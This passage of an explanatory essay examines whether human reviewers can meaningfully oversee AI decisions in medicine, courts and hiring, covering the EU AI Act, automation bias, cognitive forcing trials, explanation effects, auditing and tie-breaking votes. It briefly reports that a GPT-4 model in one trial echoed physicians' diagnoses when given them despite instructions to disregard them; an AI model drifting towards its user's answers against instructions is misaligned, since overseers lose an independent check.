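1. The reviewer forms a view of the case that does not depend on the machine's.
2. When the two views differ, she can tell which is right.
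3. She has the time, the authority and a reason to overrule the machine when it is wrong.

Each assumption behind human oversight can fail on its own. A reviewer who reads the machine's answer first may never form her own view. If she does disagree, she may defer to the machine even when she is right. And even if she is sure the machine is wrong, she may not have time to challenge it when she has forty more cases to get through that day.

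### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires human oversight of "high-risk" AI, which includes many systems used in hiring, policing and medicine. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the Act expects overseers to be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, override or disregard it, and intervene. Under Article 14, they should also remain aware of automation bias, the tendency of "automatically relying or over-relying on the output". Organisations that use these systems have duties too. *The EU AI Act*, a guide for healthcare facilities, explains that a hospital must put qualified staff in charge of each high-risk system and give them the authority and technical means to adapt it or switch it off.

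These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus had postponed them. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as hiring, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that EU safety law already covers.

Requiring only awareness of a bias sets a low standard. The physicians in Qazi's first trial had trained in evaluating a chatbot's answers, yet its errors still lowered their scores. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do, with little regard for whether anyone could do it at every decision. An employer could train its staff and give them an override button without ever finding out how many of the machine's errors they catch.

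### Rubber stamps and crumple zones

Ben Green made a similar criticism of governments in 2022, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. He examined 41 policies and argued that they assume, without evidence, that people can provide the oversight required. According to the summary in *Cybernetic and Epistemic* (2026), he argues that the policies work as rubber stamps in practice. Green also thinks they can make matters worse, because an agency may adopt a poor algorithm on the grounds that a person will check each decision, and then blame that person when things go wrong. He wants agencies to produce evidence that their reviewers can provide the required oversight before using it to justify adopting an algorithm.

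Human oversight has a mixed record in courts and child protection. The hotline workers in Allegheny County made up for many wrong scores, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city made predictions worse by departing from the algorithm's advice. Neither group was simply a "rubber stamp", but nobody could have told from their job descriptions which one would help. Green's demand for evidence therefore seems right, even if his view of reviewers is too gloomy.

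The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for the problem of misplaced blame. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash. Similarly, a person in an automated system can become the part that "bears the brunt of the moral and legal responsibilities when the overall system malfunctions", as quoted in Dovetail's *Avoiding the moral crumple zone*. Dovetail's example is the biased model that misled clinicians in Jabbour's experiment. In a real hospital, an individual doctor would sign each of those misdiagnoses, although the pattern came from the model.

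Accountability can still justify keeping a human decision-maker who adds no accuracy, because an algorithm cannot answer legally or ethically for a decision (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond AI advice*). But it is fair to blame people only for what they could have done differently. A commentary by Davy van de Sande and two colleagues, described in Duke Health's *Comment*, lists what clinicians need for meaningful oversight: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it and a practical way to intervene. A doctor who lacks these is in Elish's crumple zone. Reviewers therefore need much the same things to be fairly blamed as they need to make the machine safer, so accountability is a poor reason to keep a reviewer who can't do the job.

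A right to appeal to a person is easier to defend, because it does not require anyone to check every decision. Article 22 of the EU's data protection law provides for human intervention when a machine alone has made an important decision about someone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* lists it among the rules that rely on human oversight. The person who appeals can bring facts that the machine did not have, and the reviewer can spend longer on each case because she sees only disputed ones. But people appeal only against errors they know about, and a woman wrongly told that her mammogram is clear has no reason to appeal.

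### Forming an independent view

Cognitive forcing is any arrangement that makes people think about a case themselves, for instance by having them decide before they see the machine's answer. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three versions on 199 American internet users. The participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. A simulated AI suggested a replacement and explained it, but for a quarter of the meals it missed the right ingredient. Some participants saw the suggestion at once, while others had to decide first, wait 30 seconds or click a button to see it. The table shows how often people identified the right ingredient.

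| | No AI | Suggestion shown at once | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions that the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

When the AI was wrong, making people think first cut the share of answers that followed it from 64% to 48%. People still did much worse on those questions than they would have with no AI, and overall accuracy barely changed. The figures imply that people who had to think first were right on about 67% of the questions that the AI got right, compared with 72% for those who did not. They probably rejected some good suggestions along with the bad ones. If the AI had been wrong on a tenth of the questions instead of a quarter, and people had behaved the same way, having to think first would have slightly lowered their overall accuracy.

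People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more from the forcing designs than others did, and participants liked and trusted these designs less. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes another experiment, in which 373 people judged whether psychiatric patients were likely to become violent. None of three forcing methods reduced the bias that AI recommendations introduced, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

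Since forcing suits some people and not others, Buçinca and her colleagues later built a system that varies its help. Harvard's engineering school reports that the system can show a full recommendation, part of an explanation or nothing for each case. The choice depends on the person's skill, how much they like effortful thought and the AI's confidence. In two experiments, with 316 and 964 people, those who used a version tuned for accuracy made better decisions than those who always saw a recommendation with an explanation. The participants chose exercise programmes for fictional patients, so the result may not carry over to clinics.

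Deciding before seeing an AI's analysis did not clearly help doctors in two recent trials. In the first, *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026), 70 American physicians diagnosed up to six written cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis before giving their own. The other group answered first, pasted their answers into the chat with the case, read the AI's response and could then revise.

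Physicians scored 75% before consulting the AI, 82% after using it as a second opinion and 85% when they saw its opinion first. The AI alone scored 87%. The 3-point difference between the two orders could easily be due to chance, but physicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps. Among those who followed the instructions, physicians who decided before seeing the AI's opinion took about 12 minutes per case, compared with 10.5 for those who saw it first.

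Everett and colleagues did not plant any errors in the AI's answers. If an AI is better than the physicians using it, being drawn towards its answers raises their scores, so the trial can't show whether deciding first protects physicians from bad advice. The AI's answers were not always independent either. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 3% of the time when the AI went first, and 48% of the time when it had already received the physician's answers, despite instructions to disregard them. A hospital that wants an independent second opinion should therefore give the AI the case without the physician's answer.

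Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether human oversight protects against an AI's errors. Their 48 participants, 18 of them final-year medical students, classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation, then lowered its accuracy from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and zero on the last ten. Half the participants gave an answer before seeing the AI's, and half saw the AI's answer first.

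Average accuracy fell from 81% on the first ten recordings to 58% on the last ten. Participants who decided before seeing the AI's answer did no better overall, and on the last ten they scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Each group had only 24 people and scores varied widely, so this gap is weak evidence that deciding first lowers accuracy, but there was no sign that it helps.

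Participants who decided first showed no significant decline in the accuracy of their unaided answers, but their confidence in those answers fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the AI. On the last ten recordings, the AI was always wrong and there were only two possible answers, so anyone who disagreed with it was right. These participants still ended up agreeing with it 48% of the time, even though the picture of the sound wave no longer matched the sound. Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and 18 did so when asked directly about changes.

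A real malfunction might be subtler than this one, or come and go. But the trial suggests why an independent view can fail to protect people. The participants had one, but nothing showed that it was better than the AI's, and the advertised 96% gave them a reason to doubt themselves. By contrast, in most of the studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed, clinicians who had decided first rejected good corrections in favour of their own answers. Deciding first gives people an answer to compare with the machine's, but they still have to choose between the two.

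### Telling good advice from bad

An explanation might help overseers decide whether to accept an AI's answer. In five experiments with 731 people, which *AI Watchdog* also describes, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the task alone. A paragraph of plausible reasoning often doesn't make checking that easy.

Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, that measured how much an AI's written explanations can mislead. Lay people and primary care physicians judged images of skin lesions. Some saw only an AI's prediction, and others also saw an explanation written by a language model or pictures of similar conditions. When the AI was right, the written explanations improved lay people's accuracy by 13.4%,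 more than the other kinds of help did. When the AI was wrong, accuracy fell by 21.1% with an explanation and 14.6% with the prediction alone. Explanations often made people more confident whether or not the AI was right.

Physicians were harder to mislead. The AI improved their accuracy by 17.7% with explanations and 25.8% without, a difference that was not statistically significant. With explanations, however, their confidence better predicted whether they were right. That could help a doctor decide whether to ask a colleague, even if it doesn't improve her first diagnosis. It also fits the earlier meta-analytic finding that explanations were associated with better joint decisions only where people received feedback. Both results suggest that explanations mainly help people who have something to check them against.

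Warning people about the machine's error rate is simpler, but it gives them no information about the case at hand. A reviewer who hears that an aid is wrong in 10% of cases and rejects more of its advice at random will, on average, reject nine good recommendations for every bad one. Such general information did not stop Skitka's students from following most wrong instructions, and it barely affected Kovach's participants. A published accuracy figure can also go out of date, as the 96% in the heart-sound trial did. Confidence figures do vary by case, but in earlier experiments they changed how much people relied on an AI without making their decisions more accurate.

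Qazi and colleagues had more success with a warning about individual cases. In the preprint *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, they gave six written cases to 72 physicians who had AI training. The physicians could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, three of which contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a score and a traffic light that rated the recommendation. The rating was an average from three language models of different families. Physicians who saw these signals scored 7.6 points higher than the others (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

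If the whole benefit came from the three flawed cases, it was about 15 points on each. That is roughly half the loss that Qazi's first trial implied for such cases, although the two trials used different versions of ChatGPT. The traffic light probably produced most of the benefit, because the benchmark figure was the same for every case, but the trial tested the two together. Glancing at a light takes a physician far less time than making a separate diagnosis.

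The main doubt arises because the researchers planted the errors. The three rating models were not especially likely to make the same mistakes, so they were well placed to detect them. When ChatGPT makes a mistake of its own, models trained on similar text may share it. The physician would then see a green light when she needed a warning, and she might check less carefully than with no light.

### Time, authority and a reason to disagree

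Participants in most of these experiments had plenty of time and no supervisor to answer to, but reviewers at work may have to approve one output after another. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue" among people who use AI agents, programs that carry out many steps of a task and occasionally ask for permission. After enough requests, users stop paying close attention to what they approve.

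In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation", that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. By the same reasoning, a reviewer's independent judgement may get worse the longer she spends approving a machine's decisions. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that deciding before seeing the machine's advice might help doctors keep their diagnostic skills. That would be a reason to require it at least sometimes, even if it doesn't improve their immediate decisions.

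A reviewer also needs an incentive to disagree. She alone is to blame if she wrongly overrules the machine, but if she follows it she can point to the recommendation, as Albright thinks bail judges did. *The EU AI Act* recommends "structured override protocols" to reduce automation bias, but a protocol that asks for reasons only when someone overrides the machine could increase it. Beck's workers rejected fewer suggestions, both correct and incorrect, when rejecting one meant extra typing. A hospital could avoid this by asking for reasons in a random sample of decisions, whether or not the doctor agreed with the machine.

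Some of the work of oversight may not belong with the individual reviewer. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed to detect malfunctions because they can monitor many cases at once. Suppose an aid's error rate rises from 5% to 15%. A doctor who sees 20 of its outputs in a week will meet three errors on average instead of one, and may miss them or attribute them to bad luck. An auditor who checks 100 random cases will find about 15 errors instead of 5, a difference that chance would very rarely produce.

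The legal scholar Nicholson Price wants regulators to test how medical AI performs with minimal oversight by clinicians, and experts to audit random samples once it is in use, according to The Regulatory Review's *Improving Regulatory Oversight of Medical AI* (2026). He argues that systems able to work this way would rely less on overextended clinicians and could expand access to care. Audits should detect a failing system sooner than most reviewers would, but too late for the patients already affected. The proposal is therefore reasonable only for systems that the tests show are accurate enough to run alone.

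### Dividing the work

Another way to protect a doctor's independence is to give her and an AI different jobs. Pranav Rajpurkar and Eric Topol proposed this for radiology in an editorial summarised in RSNA's *Researchers Advocate for Separate Roles Between AI and Humans* (2025). In one arrangement, the AI gathers the relevant history from the patient's records and the radiologist interprets the scan. In a second, the radiologist reads the scan and the AI drafts the report. In a third, the hospital sorts cases by difficulty, leaving some to the AI, some to a radiologist and some to both.

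Rajpurkar and Topol want pilot programmes to test these ideas in clinics. For now, the best support for the third arrangement is Agarwal's calculation that it was often better for the AI or the radiologist to decide alone. But a hospital that let the AI clear normal scans by itself would depart from the advice that clinicians approve every output. In the first arrangement, the radiologist may never learn of an earlier cancer if the AI's summary leaves it out.

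Berger and colleagues propose having one person and an AI judge each case separately, with the AI advising no one. If they agree, their answer stands, and if they disagree, a second person breaks the tie. The researchers simulated this procedure rather than running it live. They combined people's unaided answers with the AI's, using ten existing datasets with over 41,000 judgements on tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrest.

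The procedure was right in about 4.5 more cases per 100 than people who received the AI's advice. It did better in all ten datasets, though by only 0.2 percentage points in one. The difference came from the roughly one-third of cases in which the first person and the AI disagreed. This table, calculated from the researchers' averages, shows how many of those cases each method got right per 100 cases overall.

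| | Only the AI was right (21 cases) | Only the first person was right (13 cases) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person decides after seeing the AI's advice | 7.1 | 10.4 | 17.5 |
| Second person breaks the tie | 14.9 | 6.1 | 21.0 |

People who had already formed a view adopted the AI's right answers only 34% of the time. A second person, who had no earlier answer to defend, agreed with the AI in 71% of those cases. They also agreed with the AI more often when it was wrong, but it was right often enough that the results still improved overall.

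The least accurate people gained most, improving by 8 points over receiving advice, compared with about 2 points for the most accurate. Tie-breaking also did better than AI advice with explanations in 11 of 16 comparisons. It did worse in three, all on spotting fake hotel reviews, where people alone did barely better than chance. Tie-breaking takes a second person's time in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the task. At the average rate of disagreement, each extra right decision requires about seven extra judgements. Berger and colleagues suggest saving senior staff for breaking ties, since that uses their time only on disputed cases.

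The procedure amounts to a majority vote between two people and a machine. Suppose each person is right with probability p, the machine is right with probability a, and all their errors are independent. The vote corrects the machine when it is wrong and both people are right, which has a probability of (1 − a) × p². It spoils the machine's answer when the machine is right and both people are wrong, which has a probability of a × (1 − p)². The vote therefore does better than the machine alone only when

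a / (1 − a) < (p / (1 − p))²

People who are right 80% of the time have odds of 4 to 1. A majority vote of two such people and a machine is therefore more accurate than the machine alone only if the machine's odds are below 16 to 1, an accuracy of about 94%. With a machine that is right 95% of the time, the vote would be right 94.4% of the time, so adding the second person would slightly reduce accuracy. Real people tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases, which lowers the limit further.

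A vote also gives little protection against an aid that breaks down completely. If the aid were always wrong, the vote would be right only when both people were, in 64% of cases, although either of them alone would be right in 80%. But the hospital could use the separate answers as a warning. The first person and the 95% aid would normally disagree in 23% of cases. If the aid's accuracy fell to 50%, they would disagree in half, and the hospital could see the change without knowing the right answer to any case. Someone would have to investigate the cause, because harder cases or tired staff could also increase disagreement. Most participants in the heart-sound trial never noticed that the AI was getting worse. For those who decided first, a running count of how often the AI disagreed with their first answer would probably have shown the decline.
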